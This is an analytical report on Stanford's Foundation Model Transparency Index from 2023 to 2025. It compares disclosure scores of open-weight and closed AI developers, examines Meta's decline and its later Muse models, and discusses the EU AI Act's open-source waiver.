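# Open and closed AI developers in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

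## How does the index score developers, and can its three editions be compared?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI developers out of 100 on how much they tell the public about their main models. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as Meta's Llama or OpenAI's GPT-4, that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), runs the index. The team behind the latest edition came from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The three editions date from October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. No fourth had appeared by early December 2026, and the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the 2025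 results.

The researchers started the index because they saw companies disclosing less about their models as those models came into wide use. Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), gave OpenAI as an example. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data make-up from the model's technical report. They feared a repeat of social media, where secrecy about moderation and data sharing preceded scandals such as Cambridge Analytica. There was also little evidence on which companies disclosed what. To collect it, the researchers borrowed the composite index from the social sciences, a method best known from the United Nations' Human Development Index. It splits a broad idea into many small things that someone can check, then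 adds up the results.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, define transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to at least a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A model has open weights when the public can download them, as with Meta's Llama, and anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model. Other companies keep the weights and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). This report calls a developer open if its scored model has open weights and closed if it does not. OpenAI counted as closed in 2023 because its scored model was GPT-4, although it had released the weights of Whisper, its speech model. An open developer may disclose nothing about its training data, which a closed developer may describe at length. The 2025 edition directly awards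 one point out of 100 for releasing weights.

### From disclosure to score

Every edition has 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions worth one point each. In 2025, 34 were upstream indicators, about the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. Another 30 concerned the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 were downstream indicators, about usage policies, monitoring and the model's effects once people use it. A company gets one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies did in 2025, and the same for disclosing how much computing power the final training run took, which only IBM and Writer did.

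The researchers score each company on a single model, its flagship. They chose the flagships themselves in 2023, but since then participating companies have named their own, with guidance to consider the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its impact on society. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a company might submit its most transparent model instead of its most significant one, and that they cannot check whether this has happened. The choice of flagship also determines whether a company counts as open. Mistral counted as open in 2024, when its flagship was Mistral 7B, and as closed in 2025, when its flagship was Medium 3. IBM and AI21 Labs moved from closed to open.

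Each participating company writes a transparency report that addresses the 100 indicators one by one. In 2025 seven companies did so, and the index team wrote reports for six others from public material such as company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched in parallel for information on those six. Per company, it found extra information on 13 indicators on average and missed information the researchers had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the researchers reviewed all its results by hand.

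Two members of the team then score every indicator for every company, each working alone. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions, up from about 85 per cent in both earlier editions, and discussed the other 138 until they agreed. This rate suggests that the criteria are clear, but it is weaker evidence that the scoring is independent, because the scorers belong to the team that wrote the criteria. In the 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues raised the possibility of using outside scorers in future.

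A company's final score is the number of indicators it satisfies. Before scores are final, companies see their drafts and can contest them or disclose more. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points from first draft to final version. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

The team discloses several ties to industry. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and Percy Liang co-founded Together AI. The Stanford center has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer in 2025. Wan and colleagues say the partnerships did not affect the scoring.

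A change in an indicator's wording can decide whether a company earns the point. In 2023 and 2024, a company earned the capabilities point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so it was enough for a developer to write that its model could summarise documents, translate and answer questions. The team came to think such statements were not very informative, and for 2025 it asked for a list of the capabilities that the company had specifically optimised in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model for particular tasks. The same statement now earns nothing, because it does not identify which capabilities the company optimised. Seven of the 13 companies met the new standard. Several others listed strengths without saying whether they had trained for them.

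The neighbouring questions got harder too. A company now had to publish the code and prompts for its capability tests to claim that outsiders could reproduce them, and two did. A new indicator required companies to disclose how far their training data overlapped with the test questions, and none satisfied it. The average score for the capabilities subdomain (a small group of related indicators) fell from 89 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2025. Since 12 of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, most of that drop must come from the change in questions.

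Other rules became more lenient. The 2025 edition asks for the five largest data sources, while earlier editions asked for all of them. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows the energy use. As a result, Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four, even though both said they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models. A point can therefore mean that a company was candid about what it does not know, which is useful but does not supply the missing figure.

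### What changed between editions

| | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the evidence | Team's search of public information | 14 company-written reports | 7 company-written and 6 team-written reports |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 reworked, 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 (57.93) | 40.69 |
| Lowest and highest score | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |

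The 2023 and 2024 editions asked the same questions and applied the same standards, so neither can explain the 21-point rise in the average score. Much of the rise came from asking companies directly for information. On average, each company disclosed information on 16.6 indicators that had not been public before, and Bommasani and colleagues calculate that this added 14.2 points to the average score. The clearest case is AI21 Labs, whose score rose from 25 to 75 in about seven months, although the team assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. OpenAI, scored on GPT-4 both times, gained one point. Anyone can read the new disclosures, but they are weak evidence that companies had begun to publish more without being asked.

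The 2024 average also covers only companies that volunteered. The team approached 19 companies and scored the 14 that agreed to write a report. xAI was approached but did not take part. In 2025 the share that agreed fell from 74 to 30 per cent, or seven of 23 companies, but the team also scored six of those that had not agreed, including xAI, which received a score of 14.

### How much of the 2025 fall comes from the choice of companies

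The average score fell by 17.2 points between 2024 and 2025. Among the nine companies that appear in both editions, the average fell by 6.1 points, from about 55.3 to 49.2. The remaining 11 points or so, about two-thirds of the fall, come from the change in which developers were scored. Five entries from 2024, which had averaged 62.6, dropped out: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and the joint entry of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

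| Company | Flagship in 2024 | Flagship in 2025 | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite (closed) | Granite 3.3 (open) | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra-X (closed) | Palmyra X5 (closed) | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express (closed) | Nova Premier (closed) | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 (closed) | Claude 4 (closed) | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (closed) | Gemini 2.5 (closed) | 47 | 41 | −6 |
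| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 (closed) | Jamba 1.6 (open) | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (closed) | o3 (closed) | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | Llama 2 (open) | Llama 4 (open) | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B (open) | Medium 3 (closed) | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Seven of the nine developers lost points, and the median change was a fall of 6 points. The mean fall was almost the same size, but only because some very large gains and losses partly offset each other.

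Even among these nine developers, the method changed. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024, but the index team wrote the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral. The average score of the other seven fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1, because gains at IBM and Writer offset much of the decline at the other five.

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports were written by the index team averaged 25. Part of the reason is that the team cannot find information a company has never published. On 59 per cent of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored. But companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable weights, which the team would have found in any case.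 Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six on these, and the others 3.5. The low scores of the four newcomers, all with team-written reports, therefore seem to reflect both secrecy and the way the team had to gather the evidence, but six indicators are too few to show how much each contributed.

The comparison with 2023 also depends on which companies are included. Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 average as a return to the level of the first edition. However, the six companies that appear in all three editions (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. Their average lost more than half of its 2024 gain but remained about seven points above its 2023 level.

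Comparing the same companies does not correct for changes in the indicators, 55 of which were new and another 36 revised. Stricter wording lowered scores, while the concessions on data sources and missing information raised some of them. Rescoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show the net effect, but Wan and colleagues report no such rescoring. They do give examples of companies that stopped answering a question they had answered before. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes) but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Some of the decline is therefore a real loss of information, though how much is unknown.

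Small changes in the table therefore deserve little weight. New questions alone could account for the two to six points that Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost, but they are a poor explanation for losses of 29 and 37 points when other companies faced the same questions. Mistral's fall coincided with a switch to a closed flagship model and to a report written by the index team. Meta's score also fell, although it kept its weights open and wrote its own report both times.

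## Do developers that release weights disclose more?

Open developers outscored closed ones on average in all three editions. Their lead was large in 2023 and small in 2024. In 2025 it was large again, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, and the median open developer scored below the median closed one.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed developers | 3 and 7 | 6 and 8 | 5 and 8 |
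| Mean score, open | 51.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Mean score, closed | 30.9 | 57.3 | 34.9 |
| Median score, open | 53 | 59 | 32 |
| Median score, closed | 34 | 53.5 | 37 |
| Pairs in which the open developer scored higher | 20 of 21 | 27 of 48 | 24 of 40 |

The last row compares every open developer with every closed one and counts the pairs in which the open developer scored higher. If release strategy had nothing to do with disclosure, that would be about half of the pairs. Unlike a mean, this count changes little because of one very high score.

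### A clear lead in 2023 and a faint one in 2024

The three open developers in 2023 were Meta, Stability AI and Hugging Face, and all three finished in the top four. Bommasani and colleagues scored Hugging Face on BLOOMZ, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration. They report that open developers earned 53 per cent of the upstream points on average, compared with 9 per cent for closed developers. The gaps were smaller in the other two domains, at 51 to 39 per cent for the model and 49 to 43 per cent downstream. Upstream disclosure accounted for about 14 of the 20 points between the two groups' average total scores. Hugging Face and Stability AI had published training data as well as weights.

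According to the 2023 paper's summary, open developers led on 17 of the 23 subdomains. The paper's detailed analysis gives 15 and lists seven on which closed developers led, including capabilities, risks and usage policy. The figure of 17 cannot be right, because 17 and seven add up to more than 23.

The downstream result was a surprise because closed developers, which run their models as a service, can watch how customers use them, while developers that release weights mostly cannot. The closed developers did not publish what they saw. The scoring was also generous to the three open developers on downstream applications. All three earned credit for disclosing these because Hugging Face's website lists the public demos that use each model, but Bommasani and colleagues call the number of demos a poor proxy for the real number of applications.

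In 2024 the median open developer scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one, though the means were less than two points apart. Bommasani and colleagues report that the open median was three points higher on upstream indicators and the same on downstream ones, while closed developers disclosed more about their usage policies and how they enforced them.

Most of this narrowing came from newcomers. Among the eight developers in both editions, the open developers' lead shrank only from 19 points to 15. But the three new open entries (Adept, Microsoft and Mistral) averaged 50, while the three new closed ones (Aleph Alpha, IBM and Writer) averaged 65. Open developers also differed widely. The joint entry of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow earned all 32 upstream points, while Adept earned one. Adept also had the lowest total, 33. Its model had open weights, so Wan and colleagues are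 mistaken in writing that a closed developer scored lowest in every edition.

### Two companies carry the 2025 average

In 2025 open developers were ahead on average in all three domains, and Wan and colleagues found the widest margin upstream. The totals show how uneven the group was. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. The first two average 80.5 and the other three 29.7. (One passage of the paper prints 82.5 and 25.3, which do not match the totals.)

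Excluding the two highest-scoring open developers is a fair test only if the closed group's high scorer, Writer, with 72, is excluded too. Without Writer, the closed mean falls from 34.9 to 29.6, almost the same as the 29.7 mean of the remaining open developers. Outside the top three companies, then, releasing weights made almost no difference to the average score.

All three of those companies sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues class a company as enterprise-only if it offers its model through its own programming interface but has no consumer app in Google's app store. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon meet this definition, and they averaged 68. Among the other nine companies, open developers averaged 29.7 and closed developers 28.

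Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products. This is plausible, but Amazon has the same kind of customers and scored 39. Within the enterprise-only group, the two open developers averaged 25 points more than the two closed ones. With only two companies on each side, IBM's and Amazon's disclosure habits could easily explain that gap.

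Two other explanations account for little of open developers' lead. One is the point they get for releasing weights, without which the gap in average scores would shrink only from 15.1 to 14.1. The other is who wrote the transparency reports. Among companies that wrote their own, open developers averaged 64 and closed developers 47. Among those whose reports the index team wrote, open developers averaged 29 and closed developers 23.

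The subdomain scores show a more regular pattern than the totals. The table gives the share of points that the median developer in each group earned in 2025.

| Subdomain | Median open developer | Median closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model information | 75% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 50% | 25% |
| Data acquisition | 33% | 13% |
| Compute | 22% | 6% |
| Data properties | 20% | 0% |
| Acceptable use policy | 60% | 70% |
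| Post-deployment monitoring | 29% | 50% |
| Usage data | 0% | 20% |

Model information covers the model's size and architecture, the models it derives from, and the time and computing power it needs to perform a set task. Every open developer earned at least three of these four points. Of the eight closed developers, only Writer did so, and six earned none. Anyone who downloads the weights can work out a model's size and much of its architecture, so a company that releases them gains little by keeping these facts secret.

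Open developers have a weaker lead in upstream disclosure. Four of the five disclosed how much data they had trained on, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored only that one point out of five for data properties. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release code that outsiders could use to train and run its model.

The median downstream score was higher for closed developers than for open ones. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned at most 12 of the 36 points, while five of the eight closed developers earned more than 12. In 2025, a typical open developer disclosed more than a typical closed one about the model itself, somewhat more about how it was made and less about its use.

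### Companies that changed release strategy

Three companies changed release strategy between 2024 and 2025, so their scores can be compared before and after the change. After switching to open weights, IBM gained 31 points and AI21 Labs lost nine. Mistral lost 37 after switching to a closed model. The changes at IBM and Mistral are in the direction one would expect if releasing weights led to more disclosure.

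These three cases cannot show that changing release strategy affected a company's score. Each company was scored on a different model the second time, against mostly new questions, and the index team wrote Mistral's second report. Scores also changed a lot at companies that kept the same release strategy. Writer gained 16 points with closed weights, and Meta lost 29 with open ones.

The disclosures of individual companies also do not suggest that releasing weights explains the differences in scores. IBM's largest gain, 13 points, was in the downstream domain, where releasing weights earns no points. Wan and colleagues also observe that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers in the reporting template, which suggests that the company put a lot of work into the index. AI21 Labs disclosed the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its closed model, Jurassic-2,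 in 2024, but gave none of these figures for Jamba, the open model that replaced it. Mistral lost all 15 of its upstream points, far more than the single point awarded for open weights.

A single management decision could also explain both changes. A firm that wants to compete on trust might release its weights and answer more questions, without either step causing the other. IBM may be an example, because in 2024, when its flagship model was still closed, it already belonged to the AI Alliance, an industry and research group that often argues for open releases. That year, Bommasani and colleagues found that Alliance members outscored the founders of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) by a median of 12 points.

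### Does the index undervalue openness?

Some researchers think these comparisons understate the case for open models, because outsiders with access to the weights can test a model instead of taking the company's word for it. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert (2023) objected that the index compared open and closed models directly, although outsiders cannot verify most of what companies say about closed ones. Nathan Lambert wrote the full critique with three co-authors in October 2023, the month of the index's first edition, and EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open language models, also published it.

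The critics mainly object that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Many questions are written for a hosted service with customers, such as whether users can appeal when the company enforces its rules against them. A research group that puts a model online for anyone to download has no such appeals process and cannot count its users. The critics found more than ten questions that did not apply to BLOOMZ. They thought it had wrongly lost at least seven more points on licensing, because its licence already stated what users could and could not do.

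The critics also objected to the weighting. By their count, releasing the weights and training data was worth three points out of 100. GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and basic model facts, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing substantial about how it built the model. The critics feared that large companies could get a high score by hiring people to write documents.

The critics' own scoring gave BLOOMZ 85 instead of 53, which would raise the 2023 mean for open developers from 51 to 62. The critics acknowledge that they were not neutral, because they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. Part of the difference in scores also comes from a disagreement about what transparency means, which rescoring can't settle. But some of their complaints were factual. For example, the index marked the owner of the computers used for training as undisclosed, although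 the BLOOMZ paper named it.

The index team answered some of the criticism in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes. It said that releasing weights helped a developer earn six indicators, including those for a change log and a deprecation policy. The critics replied that GPT-4 had earned five of the six even though OpenAI had not released its weights. The team also said that a developer would earn points on user data if it stated that it did not store or sell any. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny practices that nobody suspected them of.

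The 2023 paper acknowledges that the index may significantly underweight the release of weights, data and code. The later journal version, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), still reports the same averages for open and closed developers.

BigCode, also an open research collaboration, came first in 2024 with 85 points on the same 100 questions. An open project could therefore score well on those questions once it could write its own answers, which supports the complaint about missed documents more than the complaint about bias. Lambert was one of three outside reviewers of the 2025 indicators, which include the stricter standard for reproducible evaluations. The 2025 edition also covers only companies, which avoids scoring academic and non-profit projects by the standards of a commercial service but leaves their transparency unmeasured.

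Verification remains a problem because the index gives points for statements and cannot check most of them. With open weights, a researcher can confirm a model's size, repeat a capability test and look for behaviour that the company did not report. But the weights do not come with a list of the books in the training data, a record of the company's pre-release tests or a count of the model's users. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about data, compute and usage. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek's flagship model, R1, yet the company earned no points in 2025 for usage data, impact or post-deployment monitoring.

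### Open weights and open source

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have released only its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not all the data itself. The index does not test for this definition, but some of its indicators cover similar requirements. Of the five open developers in 2025, only IBM earned the points for releasing code and for describing its data in enough detail to replicate.

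Critics call the looser use of the term "open-washing", meaning that a company gets the reputation and legal advantages of open source while sharing little. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) lists several forms, including withholding parts of the technology, withholding documentation, and limiting access through sign-up forms or restrictive licences. A low index score does not prove open-washing, since a company may state plainly that it is releasing only the weights.

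The open-source label has legal consequences in the European Union. Article 53 of the AI Act sets four documentation duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for roughly what the index calls foundation models. It waives two of them for open-source models, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains. The waiver does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

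| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities on request | Waived | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Waived | Required |
| Policy on complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |

The exemption doesn't reduce what providers must publish, because neither of the waived documents had to be made public. It could still reduce disclosure indirectly, since the EU's voluntary Code of Practice encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation they prepare for regulators, and exempt companies may not prepare any. When Wan and colleagues wrote, IBM was the only one of the five open developers to have signed the code. Seven of the eight closed developers had signed, including xAI, which accepted only part of it.

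It is less clear which models qualify. To use the waiver, a provider must release the model under a "free and open-source licence" and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns that the Act does not define such licences precisely, which leaves room for open-washing. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that either a strict or a loose definition could cause problems. If regulators apply the Open Source Initiative's definition, most current open-weight models, including Llama and DeepSeek's, would lose the waiver, and companies might stop releasing them. If regulators require only downloadable weights, some very capable models could escape scrutiny.

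The public summary of training data may matter more for future scores, because every provider must publish one, whatever its licence. The duty took effect in August 2025 and penalties followed a year later, too late to affect the 2025 edition. The summary covers data acquisition, about which the best-known open developers disclosed little. Meta earned four of the 12 points in that category, and Alibaba and DeepSeek earned two each. Wan and colleagues have aligned their data indicators with the EU's template for the summary and expect scores to rise as companies comply.

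## Why did Meta fall from first place to the lower half?

Meta came first in 2023 with 54 points, one more than Hugging Face. In 2024 it scored 60 for the same model, Llama 2, but came sixth of 14. In 2025, with Llama 4 as its flagship, it scored 31 and came ninth of 13. Stanford HAI noted that Meta went from first to last among the six companies included in every edition.

Meta lost first place in 2024, a year before its score fell. When the 2024 edition invited companies to add unpublished information, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and Amazon 29, while Meta gained six. Three of the five entries that finished ahead of Meta (Aleph Alpha, IBM and Microsoft) were new to the index. Meta's drop to sixth place had more to do with other companies than with Meta, but that does not explain its 29-point loss in 2025.

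### What earned Meta its early points

Much of Meta's early score came from *Llama 2*, the long technical paper that Touvron and colleagues at Meta published with the model in July 2023. It describes each stage of training. Meta first trained the model to predict the next token across 2 trillion tokens of text, then fine-tuned it on 27,540 example prompts and answers from hired annotators. Annotators next compared more than a million pairs of the model's answers, and Meta trained the model to give the kind of answer they preferred. An appendix gives the annotators' instructions.

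The paper also reports that training took 3.3 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) and emitted an estimated 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Few companies published such figures. In 2023 Meta earned 57 per cent of the points for compute, while the ten companies averaged 17 per cent. Meta also earned every point for basic facts about the model and for access to it.

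Touvron and colleagues describe how more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to make Llama 2 produce harmful answers. They also report how often it and rival models responded unsafely to about 2,000 hostile prompts.

Meta had begun disclosing less about its training data before the index existed. Its paper on the first Llama model listed the datasets and the share that each contributed. The Llama 2 paper, published five months later, describes the data only as a new mix of publicly available material that excluded data from Meta's own products.

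### Where the 29 points went

Wan and colleagues found that Meta lost points in all three domains. One sentence in their paper gives Meta's total loss since 2024 as 23 points, but that is the loss since 2023. The domain totals below are calculated from the losses in each domain and Meta's subdomain scores.

| Domain | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 15 of 32 | 7 of 34 | −8 |
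| Model | 25 of 33 | 12 of 30 | −13 |
| Downstream | 20 of 35 | 12 of 36 | −8 |
| Total | 60 | 31 | −29 |

In 2025, Meta was close to the median company in two of the three domains. It earned 7 upstream points, compared with a median of 6, and 12 model points, compared with a median of 13. It fell furthest behind in the downstream domain, where the median was 18. Meta earned none of the five points for usage data, one of seven for impact and two of seven for post-deployment monitoring. In the model domain, half of the points it missed concerned risks and mitigations.

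Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 as two models, Scout and Maverick. It published a model card, a short document that summarises a model's properties and tests, but no technical report like the one for Llama 2. The table compares what Meta disclosed about the two generations.

| Information | Llama 2 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Published | None |
| Amount of training data | 2 trillion tokens | About 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick |
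| Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Nvidia H100 chips, number not given |
| GPU hours | 3.3 million | 7.38 million |
| Training emissions | 539 tonnes | 1,999 tonnes |
| Training stages and objectives | Disclosed | No equivalent disclosure |
| Instructions for people creating data | Disclosed | No equivalent disclosure |
| Prohibited model behaviours | Three categories | No equivalent disclosure |

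The three categories of prohibited behaviour for Llama 2, each with examples, were criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice, for example on medicine or law. A developer could use such a list to check whether the model refused what Meta intended it to refuse.

The loss of the chip count matters less, but without it an outsider cannot tell how large a cluster Meta used or how long the training took. A total of 7.38 million GPU hours could mean 10,000 chips running for about a month or 30,000 running for about ten days.

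Meta still published some information that its largest competitors withheld. Among the big American technology companies in the index, only Meta disclosed anything about the environmental impact of training. The 1,999 tonnes of emissions are a location-based estimate, which reflects the local electricity supply. Meta also gave a market-based figure of zero, because it matches its electricity use by buying clean and renewable energy. The Llama 4 model card is also more specific about data than the Llama 2 paper in one respect, since it lists public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant among the sources.

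Meta's score somewhat understates what a reader can learn from its documents. Meta received no credit for the compute or energy used in the final training run, although it published the GPU hours and each chip's maximum power draw, 700 watts. Multiplying the two gives an upper estimate of about 5.2 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone.

### Harder questions or less disclosure?

Meta's fall was much larger than the median fall of 6 points among the nine companies scored in both years. The change in reporting method cannot explain it, because Meta wrote its own report in 2025 (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Six other companies wrote their own reports in both years, and their median fall was only 4 points.

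The new questions still account for part of the loss. Earlier editions gave one point each for disclosing a model's inputs, outputs, components, size and architecture, but the 2025 edition combines all five in one indicator. Meta had earned all five points, but the same information is now worth only one. It could make up the other four only by answering new questions, many of them about usage, monitoring and internal organisation.

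This change may have hurt Meta more than the median suggests, because open developers disclose basic facts about their models more readily than other information. Meta was the only one of the nine companies with an open flagship in both years, so there is no comparison in the group for estimating how much the new questions would have lowered the score of a developer that stayed open and disclosed as much as before.

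Meta also lost points because it disclosed less on topics where the questions barely changed. Wan and colleagues carried over the indicator on prohibited behaviours from the earlier editions, and they describe the questions about training methods as largely the same. In 2025 Meta earned none of the three points for methods.

A technical report would probably have supplied several of the missing answers, but its absence only partly explains the gaps. Meta had at least four weeks to write its transparency report and could have included the same information there, or added it after seeing its draft score. It did not fill the gaps when the index team asked about them.

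Wan and colleagues link the lost disclosures to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Other companies gave commercial reasons for withholding information. Google wrote that exact compute figures could expose trade secrets, and Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property on 27 indicators. Meta competes with both and may have had similar concerns, but the paper quotes no such explanation from it.

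Copyright lawsuits explain little of Meta's fall in 2025, although Wan and colleagues think they discourage disclosure about training data across the industry. Meta had already stopped naming its datasets with Llama 2, when it still scored well, and several of the points it later lost had nothing to do with where the data came from.

Meta became more secretive before it reorganised its AI work, which also counts against the popular account that the reorganisation caused the change. As late as July 2024, Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a long technical paper that gave the training compute and the number of chips. The index never scored Llama 3, so the paper did not count towards Meta's score. The change came with Llama 4 in April 2025. According to VentureBeat, Llama 4 met mixed reviews and Meta eventually admitted to gaming benchmarks, which apparently prompted its chief executive,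 Mark Zuckerberg, to overhaul the company's AI operations that summer.

Meta released Llama 4 months before the overhaul, so the overhaul cannot have caused the model's thin documentation, though it might have affected how much effort Meta put into revising its answers that August and September. The best-supported explanation is that Meta published less about Llama 4 from the start and chose not to fill the gaps later, while the new questions made its fall steeper. It is not known whether the cause was commercial caution, a hurried release or a lack of interest in the index.

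### What Meta has released since Llama 4

The reorganisation did change Meta's policy on weights. The new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the model as closed and as a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy. Zuckerberg wrote the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

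Meta planned to release closed models first, partly to manage safety risks, and open versions later, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Its releases since then have roughly followed that order. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a home computer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that the model was released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. Meta also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

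Meta released a downloadable version of Muse Spark on 15 October, about nine weeks after that promise. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. The weights come under Meta's own licence, which is more restrictive than Glimmer's. It has what the company calls "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free.

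By then Muse Spark was no longer Meta's strongest model. Three days earlier the company had launched a new flagship series, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as its most capable models. Customers can use them through Meta's programming interface or its coding product, but Meta did not release the weights. Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company would not say whether it ever would release them. Alexandr Wang, who leads the division, told Fried that Meta was "still committed to open source". A smaller model, Muse Ember, followed on 9 November, and Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) announced it as a service offered through the same programming interface.

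Meta has published safety documents with its new models, though not always in full at launch. For Muse Wonder, it prepared a model card with some details and said a fuller report would follow. Fried reported that Meta had strengthened its protections for personal information and its safeguards against cyber and biological misuse.

The documentation for Muse Spark Open followed the same pattern. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights, and tested it for the most severe risks under the company's own safety framework. Meta reported that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The model card contains the detailed results, and Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", so anyone could download the weights before that report was available. If a later report reveals a problem, a company can restrict access to a closed model, but it cannot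 recall weights that people have already copied.

No edition of the index has scored a Muse model, so it is unclear whether these documents would earn more points than those for Llama 4. The score would depend partly on which model Meta nominated. The index's guidance on resources, capability and impact favours Muse Wonder, Meta's flagship, and nominating it would make Meta a closed developer in the index for the first time. Nominating Muse Spark Open would keep Meta in the open group, even though it now reserves its strongest model for its own services.

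## How much do open developers disclose about risks and mitigations?

IBM earned nine of the ten points for risks and mitigations in 2025, more than any other company. The three best-known open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, together earned three of a possible 30 points. Open developers scored higher on average than closed ones on risks, but only because of one company. Their average score on mitigations was lower, mostly because of one indicator.

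### The ten indicators

The Risks subdomain covers which harms a developer considered and how it tested for them. The Model Mitigations subdomain covers what the developer did in post-training to reduce those harms, and has one indicator on protecting the weights from theft. Wan and colleagues name the companies that satisfied each indicator in most cases, and the remaining counts in the table follow from the subdomain scores.

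| Indicator | What earns the point | Open (of 5) | Closed (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | A complete list of the risks considered | 4 | 5 |
| Risk evaluation | Numerical results for most of those risks, published at release | 2 | 2 |
| Reproducible risk evaluation | Open-source code and prompts for repeating the tests | 1 | 0 |
| Outside evaluation before release | The evaluators' names, terms and payments, or a statement that there were none | 1 | 1 |
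| Contracted evaluators | Figures on everyone hired to evaluate risks, or a statement that there was no one | 2 | 3 |
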